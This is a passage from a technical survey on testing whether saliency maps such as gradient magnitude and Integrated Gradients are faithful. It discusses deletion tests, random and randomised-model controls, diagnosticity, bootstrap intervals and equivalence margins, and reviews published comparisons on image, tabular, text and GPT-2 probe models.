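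Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much these choices can matter. They tested seven saliency methods on a Vision Transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Neither gradient magnitude nor Integrated Gradients was among the seven, but the same pitfalls apply to them. The table gives deletion scores for two of the tested methods: Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients, and its variant HiResCAM. The attention mask removes a patch by preventing the network from attending to it.

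| Deletion score (lower is better) | Black | White | Lowest intensity in the scan | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM's lead over random | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

Grad-CAM's lead over the random control ranges from almost nothing to 0.176, mostly because the control's score varies while Grad-CAM's hardly changes. The black and white values lay outside the intensity range of the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think these unfamiliar values disrupted the predictions whichever patches they replaced. HiResCAM does slightly worse than random with black patches and clearly better with the attention mask. A tester who reports the lead over random should therefore report both raw scores too.

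The value of $k$ had a smaller effect. Over the whole deletion curve, Grad-CAM tied with Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights and gradients across layers. Over the first 30% of the curve, Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead, scoring 0.110 to Grad-CAM's 0.117 (lower is better). If users will see only the top tenth of a map, it makes sense to base the main comparison on that tenth.

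The ranking of Grad-CAM and attention weights reversed when the target score changed. With the attention mask, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the last layer's attention weights scored 0.407 (lower is better). But Grad-CAM explains one class, while attention weights are the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score worsened to 0.475, behind the attention weights. They also switched to absolute gradients for the averaged maps, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole change. The same mismatch arises when attention weights are compared with a gradient map or an IG map.

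### Three controls

Perturbing features in random order controls for the damage that any perturbation does. Two more controls check for maps that score well without reflecting anything the model has learned.

| Control | How to obtain the order | What a map shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Shuffle the parts, several times per example | Its top parts matter more than average parts |
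| Edge filter | Rank pixels by the strength of the edges in the image, without using the model | It does more than trace outlines |
| Randomised model | Compute the map on a copy of the model with random weights | Its order depends on what the model learned |

The random control should remove the same kind of unit as the map. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares single tokens with random tokens, token pairs with random pairs, and pairs of longer spans with random span pairs. If a saliency map marks compact regions of an image, a fair control removes random regions rather than scattered pixels. Some measures have a known expected value for a random map, such as zero for SaCo, the measure proposed in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024). Deletion scores have no such fixed value, as the breast MRI results show, so the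 tester has to measure the random map's score.

An edge filter is a demanding control for photographs because most classifiers rely on outlines. For text, a tester could rank the tokens from rarest to most common, a ranking that also doesn't depend on the model.

Wang and colleagues describe randomising a model either by giving it random initial weights or by shuffling a layer's trained weights. The tester should use the randomised copy only to rank the input's parts, then remove them in that order from inputs to the trained model. Each attribution method needs its own version of this control, because IG multiplies by the input and its map can therefore show the image's outlines even when the weights are random.

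Afifi instead ran the whole deletion test on the randomised copies. Perturbing the top stop changed the choice in 47% of steps for the trained networks with the plain attention encoder and in 27% for their randomised copies. For one of the two graph-based encoders, the figures were 49% and 12%. Afifi concludes that part of the plain encoder's saliency comes from its architecture. But the randomised copies also produced the choices in this test, so the 27% may only mean that their choices were easy to change.

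### How often the test prefers the better map

Even with good controls, a perturbation test can prefer the worse of two maps. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define the diagnosticity of a test $F$ as the probability that it prefers the more faithful map. If $u \succ v$ means that map $u$ is more faithful than map $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ that the test scores it as more faithful, then

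$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Nobody knows for certain which of two maps is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues use pairs in which one map very probably is. For each pair, they draw a text, compute a map with a randomly chosen attribution method, and pair it with a map of random numbers. They estimate diagnosticity as the share of pairs in which the test rates the computed map as more faithful. If the random map is more faithful in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$.

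The comparison used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models. Comprehensiveness preferred the computed map in about 76% of the pairs and sufficiency in about 74%. A test that only checks whether removing the top token changes the predicted label preferred it in about 9%. Most pairs in that test were ties rather than preferences for the random map, because removing one token rarely changes the label. Ties count against the test.

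A diagnosticity of 76% means that the test fails to rank the computed map above a random one in about one pair in four. It may do worse at separating gradient magnitude from Integrated Gradients, because their maps are probably closer in quality. The estimate also assumes that computed maps are better than random ones, so using it to support the finding that a gradient map beats the random control would be circular.

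Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, report diagnosticity separately for each attribution method. For a normalised form of comprehensiveness, the results were much lower:

| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.535 | 0.394 |
| AG (news articles) | 0.435 | 0.314 |
| Evidence Inference (medical abstracts) | 0.298 | 0.282 |
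| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.445 | 0.443 |

Only one of the eight values is above one half. The earlier study's choice of methods may explain part of the difference. Chan and colleagues included word omission, which scores a token by the drop in probability when that token is removed. Comprehensiveness measures nearly the same thing, so it should favour word omission. Zhao and Aletras also set negative drops to zero, which may have produced more ties.

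They draw another explanation from an abstract about the drug aliskiren. DeepLIFT's highest-ranked tokens included many repetitions of the drug's name and of words such as "from" and "in". The random map covered a wider variety of words, and removing its top tokens lowered the probability slightly more. In such a case, diagnosticity can't show whether the map or the test was at fault. A tester who finds diagnosticity near or below one half for either method should not use that test to compare the two.

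Random scores don't work as a bad example when the explanation is a model's own stated reasons, because random text isn't a plausible reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edited two copies of a language model to encode different false facts. In one copy Rihanna is a researcher and in the other she is a lawyer, so both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

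None of the seven measures tested scored significantly above 0.5 for every model and task. One of them, CC-SHAP, checks whether the same input tokens influence a model's answer and its explanation, which is close to judging stated reasons by a saliency map. On an analogy task, it scored 0.345 with one model and 0.898 with another, though both figures are uncertain because the edits often seem to have failed on that task. Still, a tester who judges stated reasons by comparing them with a saliency map should first try the procedure on a model whose reasons are known.

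### Similar maps and similar findings

Many comparisons of gradient magnitude and Integrated Gradients report how similar the maps are. Suppose the input has $d$ parts, and let $T_G$ and $T_{IG}$ be the sets of the $k$ parts that each method ranks highest. The top-$k$ overlap is

$$O_k = \frac{|T_G \cap T_{IG}|}{k}$$

If one of the rankings were random, each of its top $k$ parts would have a probability of $k/d$ of being in the other top set, so $k/d$ is the overlap expected by chance. This is 50% for the top 10 words of a 20-word sentence and 1% for the top 10 of 1,000 image patches. An overlap of 50% would therefore be strong evidence that the rankings agree for the image, but no evidence of agreement for the sentence.

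Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared parts by the number of distinct parts across both sets. Two top-three sets that share two parts have an overlap of 67% but a Jaccard index of 50%, since they contain four distinct parts.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of part $i$ and there are no ties,

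$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the three-feature example with a zero IG baseline, the rank differences are 2, 1 and 1, so $\rho = 1 - 36/24 = -0.5$. In a large image, $\rho$ is determined mostly by low-ranked pixels that the test may never remove, so the overlap at the tested value of $k$ is more relevant to a perturbation test.

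Neither measure shows whether the finding would change. The two invented models below have 20 features each, and zero is both the IG baseline and the replacement value.

In the first model, two features have weight 4 and value 1, two have weight 1 and value 6, and the rest have weight 0. With $k = 2$, gradient magnitude selects the two features with weight 4, and Integrated Gradients selects the two with weight 1.

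In the second model, one feature contributes $10\min(x, 1)$ and has the value 2, so it is saturated. The other 19 features each have the value 1, and their weights fall in equal steps from 1.09 to 0.91. With $k = 5$, the saturated feature ranks first under Integrated Gradients and last under gradient magnitude. Both methods rank the other features in the same order.

| | First model | Second model |
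|---|---|---|
| Top-$k$ overlap (chance level) | 0% (10%) | 80% (25%) |
| Drop in output, gradient magnitude | 8 | 5.35 |
| Drop in output, Integrated Gradients | 12 | 14.30 |
| Average drop, random control | 2 | 7.25 |
| Maps that beat the control | Both | Only Integrated Gradients |

The first model's two maps share no top features, yet both support the same finding. The second model's maps overlap by 80% and have a rank correlation of 0.71, but the finding fails with gradient magnitude because one feature moved. The tester therefore has to repeat the perturbation test and compare its results rather than the maps.

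### An example with two models

Suppose a tester wants to know whether saliency maps are more faithful for model A than for model B. The scores below are invented, and each is the average drop in the target score minus the drop for the random control.

| | Gradient magnitude | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Gap, A − B | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Model A is ahead with both methods, but its lead is much smaller with Integrated Gradients. The interaction measures how much the gap depends on the method:

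$$(0.21 - 0.10) - (0.32 - 0.28) = 0.11 - 0.04 = 0.07$$

To find out whether 0.07 is more than sampling noise, the tester computes the same quantity for every example. Let $a_i^G$ and $a_i^{IG}$ be the drops for example $i$ in model A under the two methods, and $b_i^G$ and $b_i^{IG}$ those in model B. The interaction for that example is

$$D_i = (a_i^G - b_i^G) - (a_i^{IG} - b_i^{IG})$$

This formula omits the random control, which cancels out because both methods have the same control within each model. The control does not cancel in the gaps between models, because one model may be more fragile than the other.

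A paired bootstrap then estimates the uncertainty:

1. Draw as many examples as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep the four drops of each drawn example together, and average $D_i$ over the draw.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If examples come in groups, the tester should draw whole groups. In breast MRI data, for instance, one patient can contribute a scan of each breast.

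It is tempting to skip this step and test each gap separately. Suppose both gaps have a standard error of 0.03. The 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.17 for gradient magnitude and −0.02 to 0.10 for Integrated Gradients, so the gap is significant with one method and not with the other. This is no evidence that the methods differ, because it doesn't test the difference between the gaps. That difference has its own uncertainty, which depends on how strongly the two gaps are correlated across examples:

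| Correlation between the gaps | Standard error of the interaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.01 to 0.13 |

The separate tests look identical whether the gaps are uncorrelated or have a correlation of 0.5. But the data show that the gap depends on the method if the correlation is 0.5, and are compatible with no interaction if it is zero.

Separate intervals for each method cause the same difficulty when the finding is that one method beats another. *Playing the network backward* (2026) gives the gradient a score of 5.91 (interval 5.78 to 6.04) and Integrated Gradients 5.83 (interval 5.69 to 5.96), on a measure where lower is better. The intervals overlap widely, but the difference of 0.08 could still be reliable if both methods do badly on the same images. A paired t-test is more suitable, and *CASE* (2025) uses one to compare the drops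 in confidence that different methods produce on the same images.

### Setting a margin before claiming agreement

A non-significant interaction doesn't show that the saliency methods agree, since almost any interaction would be non-significant on a small enough test set. To claim agreement, the tester needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest change in the gap that would not matter in practice. If a lead of less than 0.03 would never decide the choice between models A and B, the margin could be 0.03. The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that the data satisfy.

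The methods agree within the margin if the whole interval for the interaction lies between −0.03 and 0.03. The usual equivalence test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval, so using 95% intervals here makes the test slightly stricter.

| 95% interval for the interaction | Conclusion with a margin of 0.03 |
|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.10 | The gap depends on the method by more than the margin |
| 0.01 to 0.13 | The gap depends on the method, perhaps by less than the margin |
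| −0.01 to 0.15 | Undecided |
| −0.02 to 0.02 | The methods agree within the margin |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | There is a real difference, but it is too small to matter |

A large interaction means that the size of the gap between the models depends on the saliency method, but the finding may only be about the gap's direction. If the gap were clearly above zero with both methods, "model A has more faithful maps" would hold for both, even with a large interaction. In the example, the interval for the Integrated Gradients gap runs from −0.02 to 0.10, which includes zero, so repeating the test with that method neither confirms nor contradicts the finding.

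A ceiling can also produce an interaction. If the probability is 0.9 on the intact input and the random control lowers it by 0.5, no map can score more than 0.4 above the control. Model A's 0.32 and model B's 0.28 would both be close to that limit, which could hide a larger difference between the models. The tester can check for this by repeating the analysis with a smaller $k$, where the drops are further from the limit.

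### Variation between training runs

The bootstrap over examples holds models A and B fixed. That is enough to choose between two trained models, but not to support a claim about two architectures or training methods, because retraining the same network with a different random seed can change its saliency maps.

In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this change on networks that predict how many more cycles a jet engine can run. They computed IG maps for 40 test engines. When they added a little noise to the sensor readings, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was 0.98. The correlation between maps from two networks that differed only in their training seed was 0.63. The figures for occlusion were 0.98 and 0.56. So a map that is stable under noise can change a great deal when someone retrains the network. The two networks may really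 rely on different sensors, so the change isn't necessarily a fault of the maps.

In the same study, setting the top 20% of the readings to zero changed the predicted lifetime by about 36 cycles with Integrated Gradients and 13 with attention weights. The Integrated Gradients maps came from an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step, and the attention weights came from a transformer, so the difference could be due to the networks as well as the explanations. Neither network had a random control, and zero was both the Integrated Gradients baseline and the replacement value, which favours Integrated Gradients.

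For a claim about architectures, the tester should train each architecture with several seeds, compute the A − B gap with both methods for every run, and resample the runs as well as the examples. Afifi used three seeds for each combination of network and attribution method in the main experiments, but only one in a check on larger routing problems. With two or three runs per architecture, resampling gives a poor estimate of the spread, so the tester should also report each run's results.

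## What published comparisons found

Few published comparisons test the interaction between method and finding or set an equivalence margin in advance. Most report a separate score for each method, so readers have to work out whether the finding changed. Some replace gradient magnitude with a related method, such as SmoothGrad.

### Similarity of the maps

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) began with interviews of 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said two explanations disagreed if their top features differed (21 people), or if those features had different signs (19) or a different order (18). All but one thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared.

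Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Feature agreement is the fraction of top-$k$ features that two lists share. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. The lists A, B, C and B, A, C have a feature agreement of 100% but a rank agreement of 33%, because only C is in the same position in both.

One published comparison tested gradient-based maps on two tabular datasets. COMPAS describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20. The comparison used a logistic regression and a neural network with four hidden layers, each trained on each dataset. The gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed strongly for both models on every measure used, while gradient × input and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly.

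Saturation cannot change the feature ranking in logistic regression, which has only one layer, so the disagreement there must arise because Integrated Gradients multiplies by each feature's distance from the baseline. This multiplication can also change the signs. The disagreement on the neural network probably has the same cause. If averaging along the path had mattered much, Integrated Gradients would also have differed from gradient × input.

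Some agreement figures look higher or lower than they should because chance levels vary so much. On COMPAS, which has seven features, two top-five lists must overlap by at least 60%, and two random rankings would overlap by 71% on average. For text, Krishna and colleagues used news articles and an LSTM, with $k = 11$, a quarter of the average text length. Two random rankings would then have a feature agreement of about 25% and a rank agreement of about 2%. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 10%, which could still be several times the chance level.

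On text data, the gradient and gradient × input had a feature agreement of 61%, although they had disagreed strongly on tabular data. Among the gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients had the lowest rank correlation with the others, but it was still closer to them than to LIME or KernelSHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution across many subsets of features.

The image comparison used a ResNet-18 and 1,449 photographs. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad over all pixels was 0.001, about what unrelated rankings would give. LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90, but they scored whole segmented regions instead of pixels. The signs of the scores could also account for part of the near-zero figure, since the paper's definition of rank correlation does not specify whether the scores are absolute. Integrated Gradients reverses the sign of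 the average gradient wherever a pixel value is below the baseline. If that happens for half the pixels, two maps with identical absolute scores can have a signed rank correlation near zero.

In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of maps for COMPAS defendants. For each pair of methods, Krishna and colleagues chose the defendant whose two maps had the highest rank correlation. Even so, everyone who saw the gradient next to Integrated Gradients said the maps disagreed to some extent. Fourteen participants had seen such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them resolved them with personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm. Five had no way to resolve them, and only two would have measured fidelity.

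The study shows that switching from the gradient to Integrated Gradients often changes which features rank highest, at least on tabular data. It did not include a perturbation test, so it cannot show whether a finding about faithfulness would also change.

### Beating a random order

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, ran such a test on detectors of AI-generated photographs in online shopping reviews. They wanted to know whether a saliency map could serve as evidence if a marketplace had to justify rejecting a photograph. They trained the detectors on real review photographs and images from ten generators. The detector they selected feeds the output of a Vision Transformer and 44 hand-designed image statistics into a small network.

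The comparison tested 17 maps, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients but not the plain gradient, against a random map. The test blurred image regions in the order ranked by each map, and the target score was the detector's logit for "generated". The table gives each selected map's AOPC minus the random map's, with 95% intervals. The last column measures how well each map picks out the region that an editing tool was asked to change, where 1 would be perfect.

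| Map | 200 photographs with an AI-edited region | 60 fully generated images | Match with the edited region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 (0.093 to 0.176) | 0.069 (0.045 to 0.096) | 0.197 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) | 0.180 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) | 0.256 |
| Edge filter | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) | 0.380 |
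| Distance from the centre | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) | 0.462 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both beat the random map on both sets of images, by almost the same amount, so the finding did not depend on which of the two was used. Occlusion did better than either, but it computes its scores by blurring regions, as the test does, which gives it an advantage.

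The intervals for the edited photographs are somewhat too narrow, because several edits can share one background and the bootstrap resampled them separately. In other runs by Kuturin and colleagues, resampling whole scenes widened the intervals by 5% to 64%. Even if the intervals here were 64% wider, the lower limits for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients would be about 0.07, still well above zero.

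A map that ranks regions by their closeness to the centre would be a harder control for the edited photographs. Its interval reaches 0.098, above the lower limits of both methods' intervals. Both methods probably beat it too, but confirming this would take a paired comparison on the same images.

The results differ when the maps are compared with the edited region. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients match it barely better than random, while the centre and edge maps, which ignore the detector, do far better. This does not mean the two methods are unfaithful, because an image generator can leave traces across the whole frame, and the editing tools often changed pixels outside the requested region. The centre map does well partly because large edits tend to cover the middle of the picture.

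The result depended much more on the detector than on the attribution method. The real photographs were originally WebP files and the generated ones JPEGs, so an early detector had learned to recognise the file format. Kuturin and colleagues first tried to fix this by converting only the generated training images to WebP. That detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no map beat the random one on them. They attribute this to the detector's almost constant output. They later put both kinds of image through the same final conversion and trained a detector on them. With that detector, 12 of the 17 maps beat the random one on the edited photographs.

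SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both fail on the earlier detector and succeed on the later one, so the comparison between the two models comes out the same with either method. This does not show that the later detector has more faithful maps, because even a correct map cannot score well if blurring hardly changes the detector's output.

The replacement value also mattered. On the earlier detector, filling regions with the average colour instead of a blur reversed the sign of the advantage for a group of maps that score whole regions. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat this check on the later detector, so the agreement between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients was shown only for blurring.

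Two earlier results fit the same pattern. Both methods beat random in Brocki and Chung's blurring test, and the signed versions of both did worse than random in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. In all three studies, the two methods passed or failed together, and changing the model or the test had a larger effect than changing the method.

### SmoothGrad as a substitute for the gradient

Because Kuturin and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, their result supports a claim about gradient magnitude only if SmoothGrad is a good substitute for it. A benchmark in *Playing the network backward* suggests that it isn't, at least for Vision Transformers. The benchmark used a ViT-B/16 and 565 test images from 50 ImageNet classes:

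| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Removal score, first 5% of steps (lower is better) | 8.45 (8.33 to 8.56) | 8.10 (7.96 to 8.24) |
| Removal score, first 20% of steps (lower is better) | 8.08 (7.94 to 8.22) | 7.02 (6.83 to 7.20) |
| Localisation against object masks (higher is better) | 0.411 (0.389 to 0.432) | 0.517 (0.498 to 0.536) |
| Share of maps whose peak lies on the object | 36% | 71% |

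SmoothGrad did better on every measure, and its lead on the removal score tripled between the first 5% and the first 20% of steps. Murphy and Shrestha also found a large gap between the two on ViT-B/16 when they ranked pixels by absolute score. Kuturin and colleagues' detector is also built on a Vision Transformer, so the plain gradient might not have beaten the random map there.

Part of SmoothGrad's lead may come from tuning. The researchers chose the noise level and number of copies that gave the best localisation on separate validation images, while the plain gradient has no such settings. They did not use the removal score to make this choice, so tuning is a weaker explanation for the gap on that measure.

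### Whether the maps change when the weights do

The same work compares the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients in a randomised-model control. The researchers computed saliency maps for a trained network, gave its convolutional and linear layers random weights, computed the maps again and measured the similarity between the two sets. If a map depends on what the network learned, the similarity should be close to zero.

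The first number in each table cell is the rank correlation of the absolute scores. The second compares the local edge directions in the two maps, so it is high if both show the same outlines.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.013, 0.009 | 0.084, 0.101 | 0.207, 0.348 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.148, 0.134 | 0.233, 0.214 | 0.277, 0.424 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.003, 0.041 | 0.010, 0.038 | 0.272, 0.362 |

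On all three networks, the IG map kept more of its structure than the gradient map. The most likely cause is the multiplication by the distance $d_i$ from the baseline, which is the same for the trained and the randomised network. The logarithm of an absolute IG score is $\log|d_i| + \log|\bar g_i|$. Suppose that the average gradients $\bar g_i$ of the two networks are unrelated to each other and to the distances, but vary equally. Leaving out pixels with a score of zero, the correlation between the two sets of log scores is then

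$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\log|d_i|)}{\operatorname{Var}(\log|d_i|) + \operatorname{Var}(\log|\bar g_i|)}$$

If the variance of the log distances is a third of the variance of the log gradients, the expected correlation is 0.25. The measured rank correlations of 0.21 to 0.28 are close to that, so the image itself could account for all the remaining similarity.

The gradient map therefore clearly depends on what VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 learned, but this holds only in part for Integrated Gradients. *Playing the network backward* cautions that sensitivity to the weights does not make the gradient faithful. On ViT-B/16, the gradient passes the weight-sensitivity check almost perfectly but still has worse removal scores than SmoothGrad.

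Among the three models in the table, ResNet-50 keeps the most similarity with all three methods on both measures. The order of the other two depends on the method. By rank correlation, VGG-16 is slightly above ViT-B/16 with the gradient (0.013 against −0.003) but clearly below it with Integrated Gradients (0.207 against 0.272). These averages have no intervals, and the gradient difference is close to zero, so the two models may be tied with the gradient rather than in reversed order.

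The randomisation left the normalisation layers of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 untouched, along with part of ViT-B/16's attention mechanism. The networks therefore kept different amounts of what they had learned, which could affect their ranking under any attribution method. A claim about the architectures would need a test that randomises the networks more evenly.

### Features inside a language model

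Attribution methods can also score a model's internal features, and here a study's choice of "saliency" matters even more. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared 116 of the 32,768 features in a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites one layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment.

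They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, then applied the attribution methods to the probes' outputs. They measured each feature's effect by increasing that feature inside GPT-2 and recording the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". They then calculated the rank correlation between the attribution scores and these effects.

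One probe had a hidden layer of 32 units. For this probe, Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.278 with the size of the effects, and a score called "probe saliency" had −0.011. This looks like a finding that holds only with Integrated Gradients, but the saliency score is not a gradient. Write the probe as

$$f(a) = \sum_h v_h\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j W_{jh}\,a_j + b_h\Big) + c$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. The gradient and the saliency score are

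$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = \sum_{h\ \text{active}} v_h W_{jh}, \qquad \text{saliency}_j = \sqrt{\sum_h W_{jh}^2}$$

The saliency score leaves out the output weights $v_h$ and which hidden units are active. With two active units whose output weights are 1 and −1, a feature with a weight of 3 to both has a saliency of 4.2 but a gradient of zero, because its two effects cancel. A feature with weights of 1 and 0 has a saliency and a gradient of 1. The two scores rank these features in opposite orders, so the figure of −0.011 is not evidence about gradient magnitude.

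The other probe does allow the comparison because it is linear, so its absolute weights are its gradient magnitudes. The table gives the correlations when Xie and Al-Moubayed increased the feature only at the last token, the position the probe reads, and when they increased it at every token. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Score | Size of effect, last token | Direction of effect, last token | Size of effect, all tokens |
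|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weight (the gradient) | 0.096 | 0.410* | 0.134 |
| Linear | Integrated Gradients | 0.256* | −0.054 | 0.241* |
| Hidden layer | Size of first-layer weights | −0.011 | – | 0.018 |
| Hidden layer | Gradient × (input − baseline) | 0.197 | −0.031 | 0.195 |
| Hidden layer | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 | 0.152 |

For the linear probe, Integrated Gradients predicted the size of the effects better than the gradient did, but predicted their direction less well. A tester who measured only size or only direction would therefore conclude that the method that did worse on that measure had failed.

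The failure on direction probably comes from how the study averaged the IG scores. The overall score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar a_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\bar a_j$ is the feature's average over 2,000 test sentences and $\mu_j$, the baseline, is its average over 100 training sentences. Both samples come from random parts of the same dataset, so the difference between the averages is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to arbitrary. Multiplying by it scrambles the signs of the weights. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. When Xie and Al-Moubayed set active features to zero in 100 sentences, the scores for each sentence had an average correlation of 0.144 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores.

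The perturbation may explain some of Integrated Gradients' advantage on size. The test increased each feature in proportion to its typical activation. Features with large activations also tend to vary more, which widens the gap between $\bar a_j$ and $\mu_j$. Integrated Gradients would then give higher scores to the features that the test increased more, whereas the weight takes no account of activation size. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tried the same increase for every feature, but on only 20 features. The correlation with size went from −0.083 to −0.114 for Integrated Gradients and from −0.186 to −0.081 for the weight. This reverses their order, but the values are too uncertain with so few features to settle the question.

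The difference between the two size correlations, 0.256 and 0.096, was also not tested directly. A rough approximation for 116 features gives a 95% interval for the difference of −0.10 to 0.42 if the two rankings are uncorrelated, and 0.02 to 0.30 if their correlation is 0.7. The gap on direction, 0.46, is probably too large to be sampling error.

The same caution applies to the probe with a hidden layer. Integrated Gradients reached significance there and gradient × (input − baseline) did not, but their rankings correlated at 0.80. The approximate interval for the difference between 0.278 and 0.197 runs from −0.03 to 0.20. When the intervention covered every token, the order reversed and neither result was significant. The data therefore do not support the claim that averaging the gradient along the path made the scores more faithful.

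All these correlations are limited because the scores explain a probe, while the effects are measured on GPT-2's own predictions. A feature may matter to the probe but have little influence on whether GPT-2 predicts "wonderful", so even a perfectly faithful explanation of the probe could have a low correlation. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know which features affect the language model. A test of the attribution methods themselves would record the probe's output after each intervention.

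They also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a clause with a sentiment word, Integrated Gradients separated changed from unchanged features better than the linear probe's weights did (0.792 against 0.610, where 0.5 is chance). When they deleted the only sentiment word, both were at chance level (0.509 and 0.503).

### Which findings held

The table includes the two earlier studies that compared both methods with a random control.

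| Study | Methods | Finding | Did it hold with both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | Gradient and Integrated Gradients | Which features matter most, tabular data | No, the maps disagreed strongly |
| Brocki and Chung | Gradient magnitude and Integrated Gradients | The map beats random when pixels are blurred | Yes |
| Hooker and colleagues | Signed gradient and Integrated Gradients | The map does worse than random after retraining | Yes |
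| Kuturin and colleagues | SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | The map beats random on the later detector | Yes, on both sets of images |
| Kuturin and colleagues | SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Maps beat random on the later detector but not the earlier one | Yes, for edited photographs |
| *Playing the network backward* | Gradient and Integrated Gradients | The map depends on the trained weights | Only partly with Integrated Gradients |
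| *Playing the network backward* | Gradient and Integrated Gradients | Order of three networks by similarity after randomisation | ResNet-50 was highest with both; the order of the other two was unclear |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | Linear probe's gradient and Integrated Gradients | Scores predict the size of a feature's effect | Significant only with Integrated Gradients |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | Linear probe's gradient and Integrated Gradients | Scores predict the direction of a feature's effect | Significant only with the gradient |

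## What agreement between the two methods shows

In the published comparisons that included a random control, the gradient-based maps and Integrated Gradients passed or failed together. Such agreement is usually too little evidence to claim that a finding holds regardless of the saliency method, because switching to Integrated Gradients changes only a small part of the experiment.

### What changes and what stays the same

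Unlike gradient magnitude, Integrated Gradients (IG) averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input and multiplies by each feature's distance from that baseline. Suppose model A's maps are more faithful than model B's under gradient magnitude. This could be because more of B's features are saturated, so the feature ranking misses them, or because gradient magnitude ignores how far each feature is from a neutral value. If A's maps are also more faithful under IG, neither possibility explains the result.

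This reasoning assumes that the two rankings could have differed, but they cannot differ in a linear model whose features are all equally far from their baseline values. It also assumes that the two changes do not cancel each other out, which the tester can check by also running gradient × input.

Most of the experiment stays the same, and each shared part can put the same error into both results:

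| Shared part | How it can mislead both methods |
|---|---|
| The gradients | The network may respond strongly to changes in parts that did not affect this prediction |
| The target score | A term added to every logit changes both maps but none of the probabilities |
| The perturbation | Unfamiliar grey patches can lower the output whatever they cover |
| The trained network | The result may be a quirk of one training run |

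Agreement between gradient magnitude and Integrated Gradients is only weak evidence of what other reasonable attribution methods, such as occlusion and LIME, would show, because those methods do not use gradients. The evidence supports the claim that the finding holds with the two methods tested, but not the broader claim that it does not depend on the method.

### When agreement counts as evidence

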